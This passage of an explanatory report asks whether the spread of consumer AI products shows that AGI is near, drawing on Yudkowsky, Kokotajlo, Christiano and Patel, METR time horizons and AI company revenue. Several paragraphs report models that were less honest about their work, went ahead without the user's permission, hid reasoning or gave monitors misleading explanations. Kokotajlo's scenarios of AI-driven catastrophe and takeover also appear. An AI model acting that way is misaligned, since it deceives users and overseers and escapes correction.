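| Alexa (2014) | Hundreds of millions of speakers and other devices | Amazon took the talking computer in *Star Trek* as its model | Mainly music, timers and simple questions, until Amazon rebuilt it on large language models in 2025 |
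| Neural chips in phones (2017) | Circuits for running neural networks, early on in Huawei and Apple phones | Huawei promoted its chip as bringing AI to the phone | Face unlock, photo processing and, later, small generative models |

Most of the fuzzy-logic machines did not use machine learning. Fuzzy logic lets a program treat a load of washing as, say, 70% dirty instead of either dirty or clean, and engineers wrote the rules for how long to wash it. The early Roomba also followed simple rules, and it covered a floor without mapping it. In 2021, nearly two decades after the Roomba went on sale, Mitchell still listed housekeeping robots among AI's unmet promises.

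Siri and Alexa are the clearest case of popularity failing to predict which line of research would produce a general-purpose model. By 2020 they were on hundreds of millions of phones and home devices, while GPT-3 had a small audience of developers and researchers. Yet general ability came from language models, and the makers of Siri and Alexa later adopted that technology to replace what they had.

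Still, five cases make a weak base rate, meaning a frequency from past cases that a forecaster can use as a starting point. No general system followed in any of the five, but even if each were an independent trial with a 45% chance of success, five failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The cases are also not independent, because Siri and Alexa grew out of the same advances in speech recognition, and the phone chips run some of the software behind them.

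A deeper problem with counting failures is that, until AGI arrives, every product that spreads will look like a false alarm, including any that spreads shortly before it. The record of failures up to a given year would look much the same whether AGI was five years away or a hundred. Whether a product counts as a failure also depends on how long people wait before judging it. If AGI arrives in 2032, someone who took the phone chips of 2017 as a sign that it was 15 years away will have been right about the date, though probably for a bad reason.

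None of the five products was general-purpose, and their makers seldom promised anything like AGI. The comparison is therefore fair when someone cites a smart doorbell as evidence that AGI is near, but much less fair when they cite ChatGPT.

### Why products spread

Ability is only one reason a product spreads. Once a product is good enough for its purpose, a lower price can bring in many more users even if the product does nothing new or better.

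Cheaper chips also let companies put machine learning in more products, from phones to doorbells, which can look like progress in AI itself. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, thinks researchers may also have mistaken faster chips for progress. Mitchell quotes him as saying that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips, "just kept feeding us", and that people in the field kept thinking they were making progress, "but maybe we haven't been".

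Default settings can make people users of machine learning without their choosing it. When a phone maker turns on predictive text in an update, hundreds of millions of people start using machine learning at once. Search engines have done much the same by putting AI summaries above their results. Such a change shows that the company was willing to pay for the feature and thought it would do no serious harm. That is some evidence about the feature's quality, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted it.

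Marketing can also change what people count as AI. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, sellers claimed to use "artificial intelligence" in everything from washing machines to phone assistants without defining the term. The number of "AI devices" can go up because companies relabel software they already sold.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is critical of the large AI companies, made a stronger charge in 2025, that the companies use their consumer products to sell the idea of AGI. It calls chat assistants "brilliant marketing" because they make a vague promise feel real to voters and politicians. In its view, the promise attracts the investment that the companies need for chips and data centres. AI Now also thinks the promise helps the companies deflect criticism. When someone points out that current models make things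 up, the companies can reply that AGI will be a different kind of system without such flaws.

AI Now explains well why a popular chat assistant would make AGI seem close to people who have learned nothing new about what AI can do. Companies that need investment also have reason to announce that AGI is coming whether or not it is, so their announcements are very weak evidence. But a commercial motive does not make a claim false. Drug companies have a motive to praise their drugs, but some of those drugs work, and tests show which ones.

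### Direct tests and user counts

Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 50% chance of having some broad ability (the numbers here are invented). She thinks 80% of models with the ability become popular, but so do 60% of models without it, since free and well-advertised apps often succeed anyway. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33, so news that the model is popular raises her estimate from 50% to 57%.

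She then sees the results of a test that 90% of models with the ability pass and only 10% of the others do. If the model passes, her estimate that it has the ability rises from 50% to 90%. Taking its popularity into account as well raises the estimate only to 92%, and if the test were perfect, popularity would add nothing. Popularity also helps pay for the next model, and testing the current one doesn't account for that effect.

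METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs one of the most closely watched direct tests. It times skilled people on software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, each model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

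ChatGPT's audience doubled between February and October 2025, then took until December 2026 to grow by another half. The longest time horizon that METR had measured more than quadrupled between August 2025 and the following spring. A forecaster watching user numbers would have seen a slowdown while measured ability was rising very fast. User growth has to slow as an app runs out of people who are online and haven't tried it, regardless of how the model changes.

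METR's figures have weaknesses of their own, and Wiblin lists four.

- The tasks are clearly specified and come from software and related work, which is probably what models do best.
- Programming is only one part of AI research, so a long horizon does not mean that a model could run a laboratory.
- The people whom METR times are new to the code. Someone who works on it every day might need as little as a tenth of the time, which would shorten the horizons.
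- Succeeding half the time is far from reliable. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at that length, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

The ARC Prize Foundation's test ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Dreyfus and Mitchell had in mind. It puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7%.

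That is strong evidence against the claim that current methods cannot cope with unfamiliar problems, but a second result from the same day complicates it. Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. These features are part of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% seems to come from the harness, so Dreyfus's old question of how much of the work people have done in advance applies here too. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

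Tests can also stop working. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real faults in open-source software and runs automatic checks on each repair. AI companies used it for more than a year to advertise their models' programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the test had lost its value as a measure, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The company's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had checks that rejected correct repairs. Prior exposure raises a model's score and faulty checks lower it, and nobody can tell from the score alone how far the two effects cancel out.

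This is a common problem. Sarma and colleagues found that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, after which the benchmarks no longer distinguish between them. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. AI Now objects even to tests that still work, because exams such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, have clear answers and measure only a narrow ability. Models have since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and the café in Stockholm lends some support to AI Now's view that such scores reveal little about messier work.

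Popularity adds more to a test result when the test is less reliable. If leaked answers let 60% of models without the ability pass, a pass raises the imaginary forecaster's estimate that a model has the ability from 50% to only 60%. Learning that the model is popular then raises it to 67%, a gain of seven points, compared with two before the leak. The gain is still small because popularity is weak evidence.

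Other facts about real use are more informative than the number of users. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop", and two months later he compared new ones to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin says that tens of thousands of other programmers reacted similarly that December. An index combining 40 benchmarks, from the research group Epoch AI, had shown steady, fast progress for more than a year, but it did not show when agents would become useful. Wiblin attributes the change to a fall in the chance of a mistake at each step, which made handing over a well-specified job quicker than doing it. The programmers could tell that agents had become useful because they were giving them their own work rather than tasks prepared for a test. They could still be wrong about how much the agents helped, since people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

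### What forecasters watch

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when the first "weakly general AI" will exist, and the site combines their forecasts. In August 2025 the median answer was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, with about 1,800 people taking part. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of weekly users over roughly the same period in which the predicted date slipped by 16 months. If these forecasters took that growth as a sign that AGI was near, other considerations outweighed it.

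The question's wording may explain some of the delay. A single system has to meet several conditions, including passing a form of Turing test and playing the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The date can slip because nobody has entered a suitable system, even if models are improving as fast as expected. Two readings nearly a year apart also don't show what happened in between. By Wiblin's account, expectations were falling in the autumn of 2025 and began to rise sharply in December.

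The median forecast on Metaculus's more demanding AGI question has moved the other way over a longer period. According to Sarma and colleagues, it was around 2070 in 2020 and around 2033 in early 2026. In July 2026 it was October 2032. They note that forecasts on such sites often move quickly after major model releases. A release can provide information about both a model's ability and its popularity, but forecasters can react to the model's results within days, before many people have used it.

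Specialists who explain their forecasts also give little weight to user numbers. Wiblin reviewed seven pieces of evidence from the first half of 2026, including METR's time horizons and the AI-run shops, and came to expect AGI about a year sooner. None of the seven was a count of users. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching time horizons, results on private benchmarks and researchers' reports of how much AI helps their own work.

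Revenue does appear in these forecasts. The growth of AI companies' revenue is the first item on Wiblin's list. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* is by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, uses three anchors for its estimates, which include revenue but not the number of users. Revenue also measures adoption, but it leaves out people who would stop using a product if it cost anything, and it gives more weight to a company that has AI do a month's programming than to someone who asks for a recipe. Most machine-learning features in everyday devices would hardly show up in it, because no one pays for them separately.

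## The view that AGI could arrive before it is widely used

User counts and revenue reflect only what companies have put on sale, so they could look ordinary even if a laboratory were about to build AGI. On this view, seeing little AI in daily life is no reason to feel safe. Others expect weaker systems to transform the economy well before AGI, so people will have warning. Both sides set out their positions before ChatGPT existed.

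### Why there may be no clear warning

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responds to people who want to wait for a sign that AGI is close before working on its dangers. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

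Yudkowsky thinks people watch each other and stay calm because they don't want to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave when they hear one, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will laugh. Before AGI, he expects plenty of results that, like smoke, are evidence experts can argue about, but no shared signal that works like a fire alarm.

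He also thinks that even if AGI is far off, that is a poor reason to delay preparing for it. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers spotted aliens who would land in thirty years, people would start preparing now.

Yudkowsky argues from history that inventors can be close to success without knowing it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but he argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

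Everyone else was in a worse position than Wright and Fermi to predict when their inventions would arrive. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed team knows, but most people forecast from average knowledge. Physicists outside Fermi's project could have still thought nuclear power was decades off while his reactor was running. Someone who judges AI by what a phone can do knows even less about the leading team's work.

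Researchers also tend to judge difficulty by their current tools. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural-network result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week. The most common answer was five years. He argues that people at the leading edge will always find their work hard because nobody pays them to do the easy parts, so the feeling of difficulty won't fade as AGI approaches.

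He suspected that many confident forecasts had no worked-out reasoning behind them. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one person said a robot could not empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another said AI could not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. A breakthrough on Winograd schemas a few months later fell short of 80%, so that prediction had not yet been proved wrong when he wrote.

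Yudkowsky's other evidence came from the first AI Impacts survey, in which researchers estimated that automating every occupation would take 121 years but automating every task would take 44. He took the gap as a sign that people were saying what sounded respectable. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum that carries the essay, offered a more mundane explanation. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could do a series of increasingly difficult jobs, and they may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent.

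The stories about Wright and Fermi are also hand-picked, so they don't show how often inventors are surprised. Another commenter gave a better reason to expect surprises. If someone rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up, the expected wait is always 20 more rolls, and that estimate is correct even just before the 1 appears. AGI would be like this if it depended on an insight that could come at any time. If it depends on many known steps, forecasts of the remaining time should get shorter as people complete them.

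Yudkowsky's essay gives no date for AGI, and he thinks predictions of such inventions are rarely reliable more than a year or two ahead. His argument undermines confidence that AGI is near as much as confidence that it is far away.

A commenter who worked on AI applications and expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did thought he had gone too far. She replied that not seeing signs of a secret AGI is still weak evidence that there isn't one. The same point applies to visible use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. She thinks there is a 40% chance that dramatic economic effects would already be visible if AGI were that near, and a 10% chance if it were not. Seeing none has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or about 0.67, which lowers her forecast a little, to about 14%.

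### Economic growth as a late signal

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, made a related argument about the economy in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He was partly answering people who told him that transformative AI had to be at least five years away because otherwise AI would already be speeding up growth.

Kokotajlo asks when people will reach the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could be the day a dangerous system finishes training, or years earlier. AI's abilities would cause both the point of no return and faster economic growth, but perhaps different abilities would cause each, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar. Kokotajlo compares predicting AI from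 growth figures to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, since both infer a cause from its delayed effect.

He lists several ways the point of no return could come first:

- **Cost.** New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might need only one adviser that costs a million dollars a day to run.
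- **Delay.** Companies have to design products, test them and build factories before a new ability shows up in growth. Winning a political argument or a war can take less time.
- **Hoarding.** Rival powers might keep their best AI to themselves, as in a cold war.
- **Fast research.** AI might speed up its own development so much that far more dangerous systems exist before the useful ones have spread.

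Kokotajlo draws a historical parallel with European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for others to change that. World output was still close to its old trend, and growth only picked up around 1850. He warns against relying on the comparison, and it is a loose one, because ships and guns spread over centuries and were not sold by subscription as AI is.

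Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive and accepts that growth could speed up before the point of no return. One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so some growth should come first. He answers that by the time AI can do perhaps 30% of human tasks, it may also be able to do enough of them to cause a catastrophe. He agrees with another objection, that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better guide than growth. Investors can react to what they expect a system to earn before anyone has used it to increase output.

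A point of no return is not the same as AGI, but his argument about cost and delay applies to both. In one of his scenarios, a government takes over a country's main computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, so AGI would exist but hardly anyone could afford to use it.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the opposing view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expects somewhat worse versions of AGI to come first, because they are easier to build, and he expects them to have almost as much impact. The world would already be changing wildly by the time AGI arrived. Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", a confusing name because AI would have large effects sooner.

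To make the claim testable, he predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 35% in four successive years and then by 100% in the fifth. Output more than doubles in the first four years, so Christiano is right. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 5% and 15% before the year of 100%, output rises by only 28% in the first four years and he is wrong. The four-year doubling has to come before the one-year doubling because any four years that include a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too.

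Part of his argument is that if a company can raise a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to build one that merely transformed it, and collected six months of enormous profits. The weaker AI would therefore be on the market before the stronger one was built.

Human evolution is the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of researchers, gives him some support in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which finds that large, sudden jumps in technology appear to be rare.

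In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage and denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He pointed out that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

His sharpest example comes from nuclear reactors. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of those that split another atom. Over 10,000 rounds of fission, a factor of 0.999 shrinks a population of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of its size, while a factor of 1.001 grows it about 22,000-fold. He thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold, where a barely noticeable technical advance would have an enormous effect.

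Yudkowsky also thinks law and habit will keep pre-AGI systems out of much of the economy. An AI that could build houses would still need planning permission, and designing a vaccine faster would save little time if approval still took most of it. He expects prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale, and economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AGI, which he expects to kill everyone. Christiano replies that AI of intermediate ability will take an intermediate time to deploy.

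Some writers have since argued that economic growth is a poor measure of how gradual AI progress is. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part began at 0.1% of the economy and grew tenfold every year while the rest grew by 3%, total growth would be about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, which would look like a sudden jump even though the AI part had grown at a steady rate.

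Gradual progress could also leave people very little time to adopt AI. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

### What each view predicts for homes and firms

None of the three writers was concerned with household gadgets, so the entries for homes below are inferences from what they wrote about the economy.

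| Before AGI | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | AI that is plainly changing daily life | Perhaps much like today | Perhaps popular but weaker AI |
| Firms | AI doing a large share of paid work | Adoption held back by law and habit | Possibly too little time to deploy the best systems |
| World output | Doubles within four years | Stays near its usual growth rate | May or may not have sped up |
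| Best system compared with products | Slightly ahead | Far ahead | Possibly too expensive to sell, or hoarded |

In 2026 world output was still growing by roughly 3% a year, so no four-year doubling was under way. That fits all three views if AGI is distant, because Christiano doesn't expect the doubling to begin until AI is much stronger. It is a problem for his view if AGI is close. On his view, output could double in the single year 2031 only if a four-year doubling began by 2027. The laboratory leaders who expected AGI within one to four years can hardly also expect growth to follow his path, unless they think the economy will take years to respond to AGI.

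The huge popularity of chat assistants fits Christiano's expectation that weaker systems will be useful and profitable. It is also compatible with Kokotajlo's view, since in one of his scenarios profitable AI alarms everyone before the economy speeds up. It fits less well with a possibility that Yudkowsky took seriously in 2017, that there would be little sign of AGI outside a secret project until the end. AI companies also advertise their progress, and their employees talk to reporters.

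### Models the public could not use

The last row of the table can be checked more directly. During 2026, companies restricted or withheld several of their most capable models. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cybersecurity abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. A member of the public who tested Astra on hacking would therefore have underestimated its abilities.

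OpenAI then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it would go ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

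Unreleased models have also produced some of the year's most striking results in mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer could check, but the company warned that the others might contain errors. The mathematician Levent Alpöge then presented a proof, developed with help from a research version of Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, reports that the communities around the proof-checking program Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. Verification shows that the proof is correct, but not how much Claude contributed.

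By late November, people inside the companies were arguing about the gap between private and public models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for the news site Axios, cites more than two dozen sources who described internal models that were much better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything on sale, but harder to control. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the same story, says that some of the models omit parts of their reasoning or give monitors a convincing explanation that does not match it.

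According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to continue training new ones. Neither company had decided to stop releases. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models the sources described. The mathematical proofs are firmer evidence because other people can check them.

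### AI at work inside the laboratories

AI companies also use their own models far more heavily than most firms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. One engineer had not written any code in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

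Anthropic itself warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Claude can produce a lot of code that a person would have written in fewer lines, and engineers still direct and review it.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Choosing and managing research is closer to what matters for AGI than writing code on request, because it takes more judgement. It is also harder to measure, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

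All of these figures are self-reported, and no outsider has audited them. Nolan (2026) noted in *Fortune* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released the June figures, which gave it a reason to make its technology look impressive. In the document containing those figures, Anthropic also called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. That is an unusual message for investors, though it also implies that the technology is powerful.

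If the figures are roughly right, they show that adoption can be very uneven. An AI company has skilled programmers, doesn't have to wait for a supplier, and has good reason to try a new model as soon as it works. Most other firms adopt AI slowly. Counting users across the economy would therefore miss a change that had already happened at one of the few companies building the next models.

### How large the gap is

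The best AI in existence is at least as capable as the best AI on sale, because the models on sale are among those that exist. Public products therefore give a lower bound on what AI can do, and that bound is lower still when a company has switched off or restricted some of a product's abilities. The best existing AI could be ahead of the best public product by a few weeks of progress or by several years, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish which.

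Supporters of Christiano's view can reply that competition keeps the delay between building a model and releasing it short. A company that holds back a better model loses customers to rivals that sell theirs, and it keeps paying for computers without earning anything from the model. Release dates mostly support this argument. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It discussed the possible dangers of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra on August 7, 2026, and began releasing it on September 3.

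Even shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI's product line only briefly. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use seven weeks later, on November 17, Exame reports. A version of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation began to appear in ChatGPT six days after that. OpenAI now describes the September decision to shelve the model as a delay to meet its safety criteria. This looks much more like a gap of months than the secrecy before Hiroshima.

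However, the average includes only models that companies release, so it will look short even if the most capable models never leave the laboratory. The models that employees described in November are separate from GPT-6.2, and some of them may never go on sale.

Competition might also weaken when it matters most. It shortens the gap only if at least one leading company is willing to sell its best models. If all of them find these models hard to control, they may all withhold them, as employees at two of the companies were already discussing. A model that speeds up research could also be worth more to its owner as a private tool than as a product. However, a rival with lower safety standards could release something similar and force the others to follow.

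When progress is fast, a gap of months can mean a large difference in capability. While METR's time horizons were quadrupling in 2025 and 2026, someone judging AI by products seven months behind the best model could have underestimated by a factor of about four the length of task that model could complete.

If public products lag the most advanced systems by six months, a forecaster who judges from those products would need to move her estimated date for AGI six months earlier. That changes little if she thinks AGI is ten years away, but it halves the remaining time if she thinks it is one year away.

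## The view that limited usefulness shows AGI is not near

Christiano expects AI a little weaker than AGI to transform the economy first. If he is right, AGI is probably not about to arrive while AI still does only a small share of the world's paid work. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made a similar argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). By AGI he means AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects it in the next decade or two, so he is arguing against people who expect it within a few years.

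### A human-like worker on a server

People often explain AI's small economic effect outside programming by saying that new technology takes time to spread. Patel calls this "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He argues that if a model were like a human worker running on a server, companies would find it easier to take on than a new employee. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring a person is also risky because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a company that was happy with one copy of a model could start another. Companies hire people all the time despite these problems, so Patel concludes that they would be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could do the same work.

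Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who compares AGI to skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants, who fit into an economy straight away. Byrnes argues that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. An engineer who moves abroad, for example, adjusts to her new job by asking questions and watching her colleagues, so her employer doesn't need to reorganise around her. Byrnes therefore predicts that AGI will spread quickly once it exists. Patel infers that today's AI is not yet AGI, because it has not spread like that.

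Byrnes's comparison with immigrants fits some professions badly. A surgeon who emigrates may have to retake exams and repeat years of supervised training before she can operate. Driving a taxi in the meantime doesn't show that she can't do surgery. She can eventually get a licence, sign a contract and answer for her mistakes in court, but an AI system can do none of these, however able it is. The comparison therefore works better for engineers than for surgeons, which suggests looking at the two kinds of work separately.

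Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work had lately involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel drew the opposite lesson, arguing that employers value people because they can learn such a task from a few corrections. He thinks a typical working day contains a hundred small tasks like this, and that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a separate training programme for each one, tailored to details such as how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

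Patel also cites as evidence that AI companies pay for training environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. This training would be pointless if models were soon going to learn such skills at work. One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job is particular to one company. He expected AI companies to release early forms of "continual learning" in 2026 and thought a human-level form might take another five to ten years.

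Patel admits that in 2020 he would have been certain a model as good as Gemini 3, Google's best in late 2025, could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, and he decided his idea of what work requires had been too narrow. Critics call this moving the goalposts. He thinks some movement is justified, and he uses revenue as a test that is harder to change, because it depends on whether AI companies earn trillions of dollars.

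### Revenue against wages

Patel wrote that the AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude (a factor of about 10,000) below the wages of knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. This overstated the gap even when he wrote. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $29 billion. Ten thousand times that is $290 trillion, more than twice the world's output. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts that output at $118 trillion. If wages were $30 trillion, the gap was a factor of about 1,000, and it has since narrowed.

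| | End of 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's run rate | about $20 billion | about $50 billion |
| Anthropic's run rate | about $9 billion | $81 billion |
| Both | about $29 billion | about $131 billion |
| $30 trillion of wages divided by both | about 1,030 | about 230 |
| Gap in orders of magnitude | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Anthropic's latest figure, for October 31, comes from its share sale filing, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports. OpenAI's figure is less certain. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. But nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave $50 billion.

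The lower number fits better with OpenAI's revenue for July to September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that revenue as $10 billion, citing one unnamed person. Four such quarters would make $40 billion. Revenue was growing by nearly half each quarter, so the annual rate at the end of September would have been a little under $50 billion.

The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past, so the total is rough. A run rate is far above a year's actual sales when a company is growing this fast. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, about half of its run rate at the end of that year.

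Wages are a questionable yardstick too. If an AI system does a $100 job for $10, only $10 appears as revenue, and competition can push the price lower still. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, according to The Straits Times. The share of wages that AI companies collect depends on three things:

revenue ÷ wages = share of work AI can do × share of that work it actually gets × price relative to a wage

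The left side is now about 0.44%. Suppose, as an invented figure, that AI costs a tenth of what a person does. Then AI is doing about 4.4% of knowledge work. That could mean it is able to do 5% and firms use it for nearly all of that, or that it is able to do 44% and firms use it for a tenth of that. Patel's argument requires something like the first case, but revenue alone can't distinguish it from the second. (The sum also leaves out other AI companies and treats all revenue as payment for knowledge work, although some of it comes from people asking for recipes.)

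Patel's view is harder to reconcile with the growth of AI revenue than with its level. He expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without being AGI, so he can reply that two companies passing $100 billion in 2026 fits his forecast. But he also wrote that models were becoming useful only at the pace that people with long timelines predict. That claim is hard to defend after the two companies' combined run rate grew 4.5-fold in ten months.

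Assuming that this growth will continue would be the opposite mistake. At the same pace, the two companies would earn $30 trillion a year by about the end of 2029. Only something close to AGI could earn that much, so anyone who assumes the trend will last that long is already assuming that AGI is coming. Anthropic's growth is also slowing, from more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third.

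Investors don't seem to expect the trend to continue either. They valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. A company likely to collect even $1 trillion a year soon, a thirtieth of those wages, would probably be worth several times that, unless computing costs or competition took most of the profit. Kokotajlo considered market value a better guide than economic growth, and here it suggests that investors either think AGI is unlikely in the next few years or doubt that its developers will profit from it.

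### Slow organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, think organisations would adopt even AGI slowly. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter Normal Tech, they argue that a new ability affects the economy only after people turn it into products, train staff to use them, reorganise companies around them and settle the laws and norms that apply. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades for AI as well.

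The economist Paul David gave the best-known account of electricity's delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little.

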